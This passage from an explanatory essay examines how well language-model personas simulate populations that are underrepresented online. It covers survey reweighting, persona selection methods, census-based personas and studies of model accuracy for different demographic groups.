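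Researchers drew the online members of these panels at random and persuaded them to join, so removing the offline members leaves a fairly good sample of people willing to answer online. Bloggers and personality test-takers are in a seed corpus because they chose to write in public or take a test. The vaccination surveys show that errors among people already online can be much larger than the error from missing offline people.

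Toepoel and Hendriks found no significant difference in personality traits between the online and offline members of LISS, according to Gaia and colleagues. This is the most encouraging result for a reference sample of personality scores, because if it held everywhere, leaving out offline people would hardly affect the average trait scores, however many of them there were. But the offline members were a small group in a rich country who had agreed to use a computer and answer surveys. The comparison also does not test whether internet users who seek out a personality test differ from those who never would.

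## What reweighting can and cannot repair

Survey researchers usually reweight an unbalanced sample before publishing results from it. They count some records more than others, or select among them, until the sample matches known figures, such as those from the census. SocioVerse and the pipeline by Hu and colleagues do something similar with personas.

Suppose half of a country's people are urban and half are rural, but 80% of the people in a data set are urban. In the data, 70% of the urban people and 50% of the rural people agree with a statement, so the raw estimate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66%. A researcher who knows the true shares can weight each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the data. Each urban record then counts 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times and each rural record 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times. The weighted estimate is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60%.

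Now suppose that everyone in the towns is online but half of the rural people are not, and that only 30% of these offline people agree. The true figure is 0.5 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 30 = 55%. Weighting removes six of the eleven points of error. The other five remain because weighting uses the answers of online rural people to represent offline rural people, who agree less often.

Weighting also reduces precision, because a few rural answers now account for half of the result. By a standard approximation, 100 records with these weights give about as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones.

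### Two conditions for weighting to work

Weighting gives the right answer if two conditions hold. First, every kind of person in the target population must also occur in the data, a condition called common support. Second, the people recorded in each group must resemble the people missing from it, at least on the question being studied.

Offline villagers break one of these conditions however the researcher draws the groups. If the groups are urban and rural, the data contain both, but the online villagers don't resemble the offline ones. If offline villagers are their own group, the data contain nobody from it, so there are no answers to weight.

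Weighting can even increase the error. If 90% of the offline villagers agreed instead of 30%, the true figure would be 70%. The raw estimate of 66% would then be four points off, and the weighted estimate of 60% would be ten points off. The researcher can't determine which case applies from the online data, because the data would be the same in both.

A better choice of groups can remove part of the error. Suppose half of the online villagers go online only occasionally, and 40% of these occasional users agree, compared with 60% of the regular users. If the occasional users also represent the offline villagers, the rural estimate falls from 50% to 45% and the national one from 60% to 57.5%, which halves the remaining error. This requires data on how often people go online, which the 2018 personality file apparently lacks.

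### How Xbox players predicted an election

The best-known success of weighting is *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues. They polled Xbox users during the 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. The sample was 93% male and 65% aged 18 to 29, compared with 47% and 19% of the electorate. Before weighting, the answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but he lost the election.

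Wang and colleagues divided voters into 176,256 groups by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Each group had about two respondents on average, too few for a simple average within each group to be useful. They instead used multilevel regression, a statistical model that estimates how support varies with each characteristic across the whole sample, to estimate support in groups with little data. They then weighted each group by its share of the electorate, taken from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.

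On the day before the election, the national estimate was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 points. For women aged 65 and over, who must have been rare among Xbox users, the estimate of Barack Obama's support was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

The figure for older women depends heavily on the model. The regression has a term for sex and a term for age, but none for the combination, so much of its estimate for older women comes from data on younger women and older men. That worked here, but it would fail on a question where age affects women's answers differently from men's.

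Adjusting for party and past vote was probably the main reason for the success. Two people who both voted for Obama in 2008 and call themselves liberal Democrats will usually vote the same way again, even if one is a student with a console and the other a 70-year-old woman without one. The respondents in each group therefore resembled the people missing from it in how they voted. The exit polls also supplied the size of each political group, which the census doesn't record.

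Few questions have such a good predictor. For the question about the bank counter, the equivalent would be how often each person used it last year, but the council has no register of that.

### Why the choice of variables matters most

Weighting usually helps less when researchers apply one set of weights to many questions. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) compared answers from more than 30,000 interviews with American volunteers from three online panels with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting, and no method brought it below 6, so even the best removed only about 30% of it.

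The simplest method was raking, which adjusts the weights to match the totals for one characteristic, then the next, and repeats until all of them match. More elaborate methods improved on raking by at most 0.3 points. Adding political characteristics to the usual demographic ones reduced the average error by a further 1.4 points.

The gain from weighting depended on the topic. For questions about political engagement, the error fell from 22.3 points to 19.4 with demographic weights and to 10.6 when the weights also included political characteristics. For questions about personal finance, adding political characteristics made the estimates slightly worse.

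After raking on both sets of characteristics, the average error was 6.3 points whether there were 2,000 interviews or 8,000. All of the respondents were internet users, so no method could add answers from the more than 10% of Americans who were offline at the time.

These results are from 2016 and concern ordinary surveys, but they suggest how to judge whether weighting will help a simulated population. A researcher should first ask which characteristics distinguish the people in the data from those missing, and whether those characteristics affect the answer.

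### Fitting personas to demographic totals

SocioVerse uses a different sampling rule for each of its three trials. For the election trial, Zhang and colleagues used iterative proportional fitting, also called raking. This method takes a table of how many people have each combination of attributes and scales its rows and columns in turn.

Because the procedure only multiplies existing counts, a combination with nobody in it stays empty. Suppose a pool of 100 users contains 60 young urban people, 20 old urban people, 20 young rural people and no old rural people. In the population, 30% are old and 40% are rural. The fitted table will have 30 young urban people, 30 old urban people and 40 young rural people. It matches the population's shares of old and rural people exactly, but it still contains no old rural people.

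Zhang and colleagues fitted each state separately on gender, race, age group, ideology and party. The procedure usually didn't converge, although 888 of the 918 totals ended up within 5% of their targets. Ideology and party are good choices for an election, for the same reason as in the Xbox polls. But the fit did not include income, education or whether people live in towns or villages, so it does not directly correct the share of poor or rural people.

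The attributes are also estimates. Language models labelled a subset of users based on their posts, human annotators checked those labels, and Zhang and colleagues trained smaller models to label everyone else. On X, the smaller models classified age correctly in 90% of test cases and race in 78%.

Such accuracy can still be too low for a rare group. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are over 65, and a model labels 90% of each age group correctly. It will label 18 older people and 98 younger people as over 65. If the researcher then gives this group more weight to match the census, more than four in five of the "old" personas will be based on younger people. Real errors may be spread less evenly, but giving a small group more weight also increases the effect of any labelling errors in it.

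For the trial about ChatGPT, Zhang and colleagues used a method they call identical distribution sampling. They drew users so that each combination of gender, age, education and consumption level appeared in the same proportion as among Rednote users interested in technology. The method is sound when the target population is a group of users on the same platform, because the researcher can observe the whole group, but it doesn't help with people who aren't on the platform.

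The trial on household spending in China required an income for each persona, but official data gave only regional averages. Zhang and colleagues drew the incomes from an assumed distribution, with one curve for 90% of people and another with a long tail for the richest 10%. This adds low incomes to the simulation, but the personas who receive them still come from users of a lifestyle platform. All six models matched official spending figures better in the ten regions with the largest economies than in the country as a whole. This would be expected if the personas resemble well-off people, though the models may also have learned more about richer regions.

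### Selecting personas by their personality answers

Hu and colleagues match personality answers instead of demographic totals. Their method treats each persona's and each test-taker's 50 answers as a point in 50-dimensional space.

The method first estimates how common each persona's answers are. It places a small bell-shaped hill on every test-taker's point, adds up the hills, and measures the height at the persona's position. It does the same with the personas' own points, and divides one height by the other:

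density ratio = density among test-takers / density among personas

A ratio of 2 means such answers are twice as common among the test-takers as among the personas. Hu and colleagues rank the personas by this ratio and keep the top 70%, or about 112,000 of the 160,409.

The next step is optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving weight the shortest total distance. The weight starts out divided equally among the remaining personas and must end up divided equally among the test-takers. The distance between a persona and a test-taker is measured by the squared differences between their answers to the 50 statements. The algorithm minimizes the total of weight moved times distance, plus a small term that spreads the weight out and makes the calculation easier. It does this by alternately scaling rows and columns, as in iterative proportional fitting, but on a table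 with personas on one side and test-takers on the other.

Finally, the method samples 5,000 personas, each with a chance proportional to exp(−cost / τ), where cost is the persona's transport cost and τ controls how much cost matters. A persona whose cost is 2τ higher than another's is about a seventh as likely to be selected.

Hu and colleagues compared their method with the two sampling rules from SocioVerse. They scored each by how far the personas' trait distributions were from the test-takers', averaged over the five traits.

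| Selection method | Distance from test-takers |
|---|---|
| No selection | 0.222 |
| Iterative proportional fitting | 0.206 |
| Identical distribution sampling | 0.199 |
| Density ratios only | 0.183 |
| Density ratios and optimal transport | 0.162 |

Their method reduces the distance by 27%, compared with 7% and 10% for the other two, so it is clearly the best of the three at imitating the test-takers. But it was built to do that, whereas SocioVerse uses its rules to get demographic shares right, which this score doesn't measure. The description of the comparison also omits which totals the two rules had to match.

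### What happens to rare profiles

Keeping the top 70% is cruder than weighting. Suppose quiet people make up 25% of the test-takers and 30% of the personas. Weighting would count each quiet persona a little less. But if the quiet personas all have the same density ratio, the cut removes every one, because they are the 30% with the lowest ratio. Real ratios vary within a temperament type, so the loss would be smaller. The first version of the method avoided this problem by drawing candidates at random in proportion to their ratios.

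The hills are also very narrow for a space with 50 dimensions. At the published setting of 0.20, a hill drops to about four millionths of its height if two people differ by one point on one statement and agree on the other 49. If Hu and colleagues apply the formula to the raw five-point answers, as they describe, the ratio depends almost entirely on how close a persona is to the nearest test-taker. This may be why changing the setting from 0.1 to 0.5 hardly affected their results. A persona with an unusual combination of answers probably has no close match even among a million people, so it is more likely to be among the 30% discarded.

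The last step also works against unusual personas. The transport plan must send weight to every test-taker, including those with rare answers. Weight sent to those test-takers often has to move a long way, which lowers the chance of selection for the personas that supply it.

Hu and colleagues found some evidence against this concern. When they plotted extraversion against emotional stability, their selected personas covered the low end of both traits better than other persona sets did. This suggests that the method keeps people who are introverted or anxious. The plot is weaker evidence that the method keeps rare combinations across all 50 answers, because it shows only two traits.

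A more basic problem is that the method can remove personas from the very groups that are missing from online data. Suppose old villagers give a distinctive set of answers, and that 1% of the personas but only 0.2% of the test-takers answer this way. Their density ratio is 0.2, so selection would remove them among the first, even though the seed corpus contained a few people like them. It is unknown whether old villagers answer so distinctively. If they answer like everyone else, selection will neither remove nor favour them.

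### What the error bound covers

Hu and colleagues support their approach with a mathematical bound:

error in an outcome ≤ *L* × distance between the persona answers and the reference answers

The outcome is the average of a quantity that depends on a person's answers. *L* is the most that this quantity can change when the answers change by one unit. The distance is the smallest average change that would turn one distribution of answers into the other. If *L* is 10 percentage points per unit and the distance is 0.2 units, the error is at most 2 percentage points.

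The bound is correct, but it measures the error against the reference sample. To compare the personas with the real population, one has to add the distance between the reference sample and that population:

error in an outcome ≤ *L* × (persona-to-reference distance + reference-to-population distance)

Selection reduces only the persona-to-reference distance. Suppose that distance falls from 0.4 to 0.2, while the reference sample remains 0.5 away from the population. With the same *L*, the limit on the error falls from 9 points to 7. Even a perfect match with the test-takers would leave a limit of 5 points. Nobody can calculate the real limit without knowing how the rest of the population would answer.

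The actual error may be well below the limit, but it can also grow as the personas match the test-takers more closely. Suppose average extraversion on a five-point scale is 2.8 in the population, 3.2 among the test-takers and 3.0 among the unselected personas. Selecting personas that match the test-takers exactly would double the error from 0.2 to 0.4.

The distance in the bound also covers all 50 answers together, whereas the scores in the table above compare each trait separately and then average the results. Each trait can have the right distribution even if the combinations are wrong, for example if too many of the anxious personas are also disorganised. A low score in the table therefore doesn't guarantee a small distance in the bound.

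The bound is also limited to outcomes that depend on the matched answers. Whether someone relies on the last bank counter depends on their age, where they live and whether they can bank online. A student in Toronto and a 75-year-old villager could give the same 50 personality answers but differ in whether they rely on the counter. For such outcomes, personas can also differ from real people who give identical personality answers, and matching those answers does not reduce this error.

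Matching the trait distribution does not correct the personas' ages or places of residence, because the distance to the reference sample depends only on their personality answers. A researcher could replace every persona over 70 with a student who gives the same answers, and the distance would stay the same. Personality varies somewhat with age, so matching may shift the age distribution, but the test-takers in the reference sample are mostly young, so it is unlikely to supply the missing older people.

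Hu and colleagues present the bound as a reason to measure mismatch in simulations of policy and healthcare. This is reasonable up to a point, since a large distance from a good reference would be a warning. But age, income and how far people live from a clinic affect many important healthcare outcomes, and the bound doesn't account for any of these unless the researcher matches them too.

### Personas drawn from census tables

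Starting from official statistics instead of posts is a more direct way to restore the missing groups. A census is meant to count everyone, online or not, so it includes the retired bus driver's age, sex and region. A program can draw these details in the right proportions, and a language model can turn them into a persona. Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas, a collection with versions for several countries, takes its proportions from real-world statistics.

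Hu and colleagues also tested Nvidia's personas. On a measure that combines differences in averages and in spread, these personas were 0.83 away from the personality test-takers, while the unselected personas from blogs and social media were 0.46 away. This doesn't mean that the blog personas are closer to the population. If old and poor people answer differently from the young volunteers who took the test, a set of personas with the right share of old and poor people should be further from those volunteers.

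Part of the distance comes from the model that plays the personas. When Hu and colleagues replaced the older model Qwen2.5-72B with GPT-5.5, the distance for Nvidia's personas fell from 0.83 to 0.70. In a separate test on American social science experiments, Nvidia's personas predicted people's answers more accurately than the other existing sets, but less accurately than Hu and colleagues' own personas.

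Hu and colleagues also applied their selection method to Nvidia's personas, and the selected ones did better on other questionnaires. However, the method does not account for age or residence, so it could undo the demographic balance that the official statistics were meant to provide. Anyone who combines the two approaches should recheck the age and residence shares after selection.

Census tables often give totals for only one attribute at a time, and drawing each attribute separately produces implausible people, such as someone who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, avoided this by using census data on combinations of attributes such as age, sex, race and state. They drew 1,000 personas for each American state from this data, then had language models add more and more detail.

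In one version of the personas, the models filled in attributes like income, education and occupation from fixed categories. In the next they added political views and leisure interests, and in the last they wrote a free description. The basic personas, with no details from a model, came closest to real votes in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. The more the models added, the further left the results moved. When Llama 3.1 70B simulated the 2024 election, the personas with free descriptions voted for the Democrats in every state.

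The same drift appeared outside politics. Personas with more generated detail more often chose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so nobody can say which version was more accurate. The census shares were the same in every version, so the added details must have caused the change. In the versions with income and education, even the share of poor people depended on what the model generated, because the census supplied only the basic attributes.

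In the example from the start of this section, census-based personas could include the correct share of offline villagers, 25%. If the model has learned about rural life mainly from villagers who write online, it may have 50% of the offline villagers agree, as the online villagers do. The estimate would then be 60%, the same as with ordinary weighting. If the model makes the offline villagers answer like townspeople, 70% of them will agree and the estimate will rise to 65%.

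To correct the estimate from 60% to 55%, the researcher needs to find out what offline villagers think, and a small random sample would be enough. If 200 of them answer in person and 60 agree, the estimate for the group is 30%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Offline villagers are a quarter of the population, so this adds only about 1.6 points of uncertainty to the national figure, much less than the five-point error the sample removes.

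## How language models portray groups that left little text

A researcher who wants to simulate offline villagers but has no posts or interviews from them can ask a language model to write their personas. The optional rewriting step in Hu and colleagues' pipeline does this.

### From the nearest persona to the requested one

The researcher types a request, such as "Generate a persona from the Hong Kong region". A search model converts the request and each of the 5,000 selected personas into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. The language model Qwen2.5-72B then writes new personas based on the request and the personas closest to it, called seeds. In the published tests, it wrote 1,000 for each setting.

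One printed example starts with a married 25-year-old man who is saving for a house and values work-life balance. He and his wife together earn $145,000 to $160,000 a year. For a request about Germany, the model changes him into Markus, 25, who lives in Munich with his wife Lisa. They both work in tech, earn €130,000 to €145,000 and are planning for children. Markus supports welfare policies, volunteers for the environment and cares more about collective well-being than about individualism.

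The persona Markus gets his age, marriage, income and savings plan from the seed. The seed contains nothing about politics, so the model supplies his political views. Hu and colleagues test these personas on the World Values Survey, which asks about political attitudes, social norms and religion. Markus's answer to a question about welfare therefore depends on what the model associates with Germans. His income, by contrast, came from the seed almost unchanged, although very few 25-year-old German couples earn that much.

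Hu and colleagues compared the rewritten personas' answers with those of real survey respondents. The table shows the same kind of distance as the comparison of selection methods above, so lower is better.

| Requested group | All personas, not rewritten | Rewritten personas | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| American high school students | 0.442 | 0.290 | 34% |
| East Asia | 0.800 | 0.784 | 2% |
| North America | 0.815 | 0.774 | 5% |
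| Western Europe | 0.846 | 0.790 | 7% |

Rewriting helped a lot with American teenagers and little with the three regions. One possible reason is that the blog corpus includes thousands of teenagers, so the search could find good seeds for them. Another is that the teenagers' survey covers topics like smoking, exercise and violence, and knowing that someone is 16 narrows down those answers much more than knowing that someone lives in East Asia narrows down their values.

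None of these groups is defined by old age, poverty or rural residence. The East Asian data include China and Mongolia, where many people live in the countryside, but a score for the whole region doesn't measure how well the method portrays rural people.

### A request for a 78-year-old subsistence farmer

If a researcher asks for a 78-year-old subsistence farmer in northern Nigeria, the search, as described, ranks the personas by similarity and returns the top ones, however distant they are. It gives no warning when none of them fits. Its training didn't cover this case either, because Hu and colleagues used requests that a language model had written from the personas themselves, so every request had a match.

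The nearest persona might be a 30-year-old from the gardening forum who posts about tomatoes. The model would change the age, country and occupation but keep what it could, such as patience and pleasure in watching things grow. The result might be a wise old man who rises early and finds peace in tending his millet.

A persona of an African millet farmer built from a gardener's blog posts would read well, but the posts contain nothing about depending on a harvest. A gardener whose tomatoes fail can buy tomatoes, while a farmer whose millet fails may have to sell a goat or borrow from a cousin. That probably affects the farmer's answers about risk, trust and government more than his patience does. The model may add some hardship from its training text about African farming, but the persona is then based on general descriptions rather than on a person.

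Hu and colleagues audited this step by checking 210 rewritten personas for faithfulness to their seeds and reliance on stereotypes. Human reviewers flagged 9 (about 4%), and a language model flagged 12 (about 6%). These low rates are good evidence that the rewriting model seldom produces a caricature or a persona unrelated to its seed.

The audit did not test whether the personas resemble real members of the group. The farmer could pass both of its checks, since he has the gardener's patience and nothing about him is an offensive cliché. Staying faithful to the seed may even make him less accurate. It is sensible when the seed and the requested group lead similar lives, but here it gives a farmer a hobbyist's attitudes. Testing accuracy would require asking real farmers the same questions and comparing the answers.

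### The people a model invents by default

Models have to fill in any details a request leaves out, and *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) studied which details they add. The researchers gave five models a person's answers to a 24-question yes-or-no personality questionnaire and asked each model to describe that person, including age, gender, race, religion, politics, occupation and location. Each model described 826 people, and the researchers repeated the exercise ten times.

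The people the models invented were 28 to 32 years old on average. Most lived in big American cities like Chicago and New York, and they typically worked in fields such as finance, technology, design or research. None were Muslim or Jewish. In other respects, the people differed sharply from model to model, even though every model was given the same answers.

| Model | Women | White | Christian |
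|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 99 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 89 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 62 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 99 | 61 |

The questionnaire answers may partly explain why the models described young people. The answers came from an earlier simulation in which GPT-4o played people whose average age was about 19, and young people's personalities differ somewhat from older people's. But nothing in 24 answers about personality suggests Chicago or a job in finance. All five models are at least two years old, so newer ones may have different defaults.

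The personas GPT-4o invented nevertheless had average personality scores close to those in the original answers. When the personas answered the questionnaire again, their average extraversion was 2.16 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.26 originally, and their average neuroticism was 3.06, compared with 3.08. A researcher who checked only personality scores would not have noticed that the personas' average age was about 30 and that none were Muslim.

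Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give everyone the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o's descriptions and from 3% to 97% in Claude's. The models apparently associated psychoticism with being non-binary, a link for which the researchers know of no evidence in real people. A model asked to portray an old or poor person could make the reverse inference, from age or income to personality.

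### How accurate the answers are for different groups

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of this kind. Ratto had three leading models answer questions from ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, then compared their answers with those of real respondents from the same groups. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values.

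The models did worse than giving every group the survey's average answer, a method that requires no knowledge of the groups. Suppose 50% of poor people and 60% of rich people agree with a statement, and the two groups are the same size. Using the average of 55% for both groups produces an error of five points for each. If a model estimates 35% for the poor and 75% for the rich, it correctly shows that the rich agree more often, and its overall average is exactly right, but its estimate for each group is 15 points off.

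The average is a demanding standard because it comes from the survey itself, and the models didn't have it. A model could correctly predict how the groups differ and still be less accurate than the average if its overall level of agreement was wrong. But Ratto also found that the models rarely identified which groups differ most, so errors in the overall level can't fully explain the result.

Across all questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics, understated them on others, and showed none on certain questions about access to services and other experiences of daily life. The question about the last bank counter is of this type. A model that portrays poor and rich people as equally able to reach a bank would lead the council to think that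 no group particularly needs the counter.

Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", in which a model receives information about one real person and answers as that person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that these twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously (see the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Pew's work depends on interviewing real people, so it has a stake in the result, but its findings are consistent with Ratto's.

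When a model gives the same answer for nearly everyone in a group, it matters most if researchers know little about that group. If 70% of elderly villagers distrust banks, a model in which 98% of them do is right about the majority. But a bank that wants to know whether it could win over the other 30% would conclude that hardly any such villagers exist.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports a result more favourable to the models. It examined how much life satisfaction varies among people with similar incomes. The models understated this variation but largely preserved the way it changes with income. If satisfaction varies more among the poor than among the rich, the simulation will probably show the same pattern, with less variation in both groups. Simulated responses may therefore be good enough for comparing income groups, but they would be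 a poor basis for estimating how many old people are desperately unhappy, because reducing the variation removes the extremes first.

Tests that focus on villagers, people over 75 or people in low-income countries are rare. Ratto's groupings include age but don't separate villages from towns, and all the respondents live in two rich countries. Even a good survey can leave out some of these people. A Pew Research Center survey from July 2026, for example, excluded people in nursing homes because it covered only adults living outside institutions. In poorer countries, comparing a model's answers with people's answers would also run into the problems that Laajaj and colleagues found with personality questions, since a model can't match human answers that don't measure what they are supposed to.

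Models probably portray an unemployed American at least as well as they portray a Nigerian farmer, because their training data contains far more text by and about Americans, but no study described here compares the two.

### An early success and an early warning

*Out of One, Many* (2023), by Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and colleagues, popularized the idea that a model can stand in for a group. The researchers gave GPT-3 short biographies based on real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and asked it how each person had voted. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a summary on a researcher's website, the correlation between the model's answers and the real votes was between 0.90 and 0.94 in three presidential elections. The model also reproduced the links between characteristics. On a scale from 0 to 1, their strength differed from the human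 data by an average of only 0.026.

This was strong evidence that a model trained on ordinary text had learned how American voters' characteristics fit together. But the biographies included party and ideology, which usually predict the vote, as they did in the Xbox polls. The method failed for independents, as *Synthetic respondents*, another page on the same site, points out. Party doesn't help predict their votes, so the model had to rely on their other characteristics.

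Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion the same year in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on about 1,500 questions from Pew surveys. The typical gap between a model's opinions and the public's was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Telling a model which group to speak for reduced the gap only slightly. The groups whose opinions the models matched worst included widowed people and people aged 65 and over, making this one of the few results that bear directly on the elderly.

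The two studies are compatible, because one asked mainly about votes and the other about topics ranging from guns to family life. Both used models that are now obsolete, but the survey company Verasight found a similar division in four more recent tests. In the last, it tried to build the strongest simulation it could. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* concludes that models can recover how the parties differ on a few prominent political questions but fail on almost everything else. The error was 6.6 percentage points for the whole sample, 10 to 14 points within parties and up to 30 points for small subgroups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it too benefits from a negative result.

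This pattern is discouraging for simulated populations because people are more likely to want a simulation for a small group and an unusual question than for something they already know, such as which party Republicans vote for.

### Whether missing text is the cause

A group that writes little gives a model little to learn from, so missing text is a natural explanation when the model portrays that group wrongly. *DOCKET* (2026) offers some support for this. It tests models on the public comments that American government agencies must invite before they adopt a rule. Telling a model whose views to represent had very little effect on its comments. The models' comments agreed most with those of government bodies and companies, which write in the formal style typical of such comments. The models also spread their remarks almost evenly over a proposed rule, whereas people concentrate on the few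 provisions that affect them.

*DOCKET* suggests that personas work better in opinion surveys because models were trained on more realistic examples of how various groups talk about the topics surveyed. If so, how much a group has written matters less than whether it has written about the relevant subject. For example, a model trained on thousands of posts by nurses may still fail to predict which clause of a hospital regulation would make them angry.

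But missing text can't be the only cause, because Pew's twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans, who write a great deal online. At least three other causes are plausible.

After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to be helpful and inoffensive, partly by having people rate its answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that models without this further training gave answers closest to the opinions of Americans with lower incomes, while the answers of models with it were closer to the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One of the further-trained models gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of further training, but it suggests that this training can make a model reflect a group's opinions less well even when the group's writing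 was in its training text.

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* found that small changes in a prompt changed the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. Amidei and colleagues cite work by Lutz and others in which seemingly minor choices in the prompt, such as how it tells the model to adopt a role, changed how much the model stereotyped people, particularly marginalised groups. The effect of wording on stereotyping is good news in one respect, because a prompt is much easier to change than a model.

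A prompt that makes a model more accurate about individuals can make it less accurate about the group, as the title of *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) states. Suppose 60% of farmers agree with a statement and the model can't predict which ones. If it predicts that every farmer agrees, it is right about 60% of them, but its estimate for the group is 100%. If it instead picks 60% of them at random to agree, its estimate for the group is right, but it matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the farmers. A researcher who chooses the prompt with the most correct individual answers would therefore choose the one that gives every farmer the same answer.

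A model's training data may include plenty of text about a group and almost none by it. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested for this in a 2025 paper on how language models misportray and flatten identity groups. They asked members of each group to answer questions as themselves, and asked outsiders to answer as if they were members. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. More text would not necessarily help, because a thousand new reports about subsistence farmers by aid workers might make the model more confident in the aid workers' view.

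The 78-year-old farmer is exposed to all of these problems. He has written nothing, others have written about people like him, and the raters who shaped the model's behavior probably never met anyone like him. Researchers could begin to separate the causes by testing the same model before and after its later training, on groups that wrote a lot and groups that wrote little. If the model already made the errors about farmers before the later training, the text it first learned from would be the more likely cause.

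### Agents built from interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each. They tried to avoid guessing people's answers from group membership by giving a language model each person's full transcript whenever it answered as that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites their main result, a relative accuracy of 85% on questions from the General Social Survey.

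The figure is relative because people don't always give the same answer twice. If a woman repeats 80% of her own answers two weeks later and the model matches 68% of them, its score is 68 / 80 = 85%. Agents that received only demographic details scored lower. The interviews also reduced the differences in accuracy between political groups and between racial groups, as one would expect if the model no longer has to guess a person's views from a label. In an interview, the farmer could tell the model about the goat and the cousin, which a demographic label leaves out.

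How much of this is prediction depends on what people talked about in their interviews. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) advises researchers to record whether an interview already covered the topic of a later question. If a man spends ten minutes explaining why he votes Democrat, a model that then names his party is only repeating what he said.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* also reports its own test, with much weaker results. It built twins of American panel members from their earlier answers to more than 500 questions and compared the twins with the real people in 19 studies. The average correlation between their answers was only about 0.2. Even with this much data about each person, the twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. These twins were based on questionnaires instead of conversations, and the studies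 asked about different things, so the results don't refute those of Park and colleagues. But they make it risky to assume that an 85% score would carry over to other questions or people.

Interviews can reach some people who never write, such as a retired bus driver or, if the interviewer speaks Hausa, a Hausa-speaking farmer. But they still miss others. Someone with advanced dementia can't give an interview or consent to one. A woman whose family disapproves of her using a phone may not be free to speak to a stranger. People who distrust officials may refuse, perhaps for reasons that matter most to a study of trust.

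An interview also describes only the person who gave it. If researchers interview the farmers who live nearest the road, they get good agents of those farmers only. To represent the rest, they would have to choose interviewees at random, as with the 200 offline villagers in the previous section.

A model could then use those interviews to answer questions that nobody thought to ask during the visit, which might save a second trip. Shorter answers can also help. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) found that the most capable models improved substantially when they received real answers from the same survey. A researcher could therefore ask all 200 villagers a few new questions by phone, ask half of them the full set, and compare the model's answers with that half's before relying on it for the others.

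## Why validation can overlook the missing groups

Researchers usually validate a simulated population by comparing its answers with those of real people. If those people were also found online, the simulation can match their answers closely and still be badly wrong about everyone else.

The council's website poll drew 100 replies, 60 of them from people who rely on the last bank counter. Suppose the council builds personas from half of the replies and tests them on the other half. The personas might put reliance at 58%, close to the 62% in the other half, when the true figure is 42%. Holding back part of the data shows whether a model has merely memorised its examples, but it can't reveal this error because the same people are missing from both halves. A second website poll would have the same problem.

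### How a 5% group disappears in the score

Even a test sample that includes the missing people may not reveal the error, because the usual scores are calculated over the whole population at once. Hu and colleagues use five such scores to measure the distance between personas and people.

The averaged Wasserstein distance compares personas with real people one trait at a time. For extraversion, this means lining up 1,000 personas from least to most extraverted, doing the same with 1,000 real people, pairing them off in order, and averaging the gaps within the pairs. The final distance is the average of these results over all the traits. The sliced Wasserstein distance repeats this for random mixtures of traits, so it also detects wrong combinations of traits. The Fréchet distance compares only the averages, the spreads and how strongly the traits vary together.

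The other two measures, maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance, compare pairs of individuals. If the two sets match, a persona and a real person differ about as much as two personas or two real people do. Energy distance uses the distance between the answers in each pair, while maximum mean discrepancy uses a similarity score.

Now suppose 50 of the 1,000 real people are offline villagers who score one point higher than everyone else on one trait, measured on a five-point scale. The simulation leaves them out but is otherwise perfect. The table shows how much each measure rises from zero.

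| Measure | Effect of leaving out the 5% group |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance for that trait | 0.05 points |
| The same, averaged over five traits | 0.01 points |
| Sliced Wasserstein, maximum mean discrepancy | 5% of the distance between the group and everyone else |
| Energy distance, in the form used for the World Values Survey | 0.25% of that distance |
| Fréchet distance, if scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.7 | about 0.004 |

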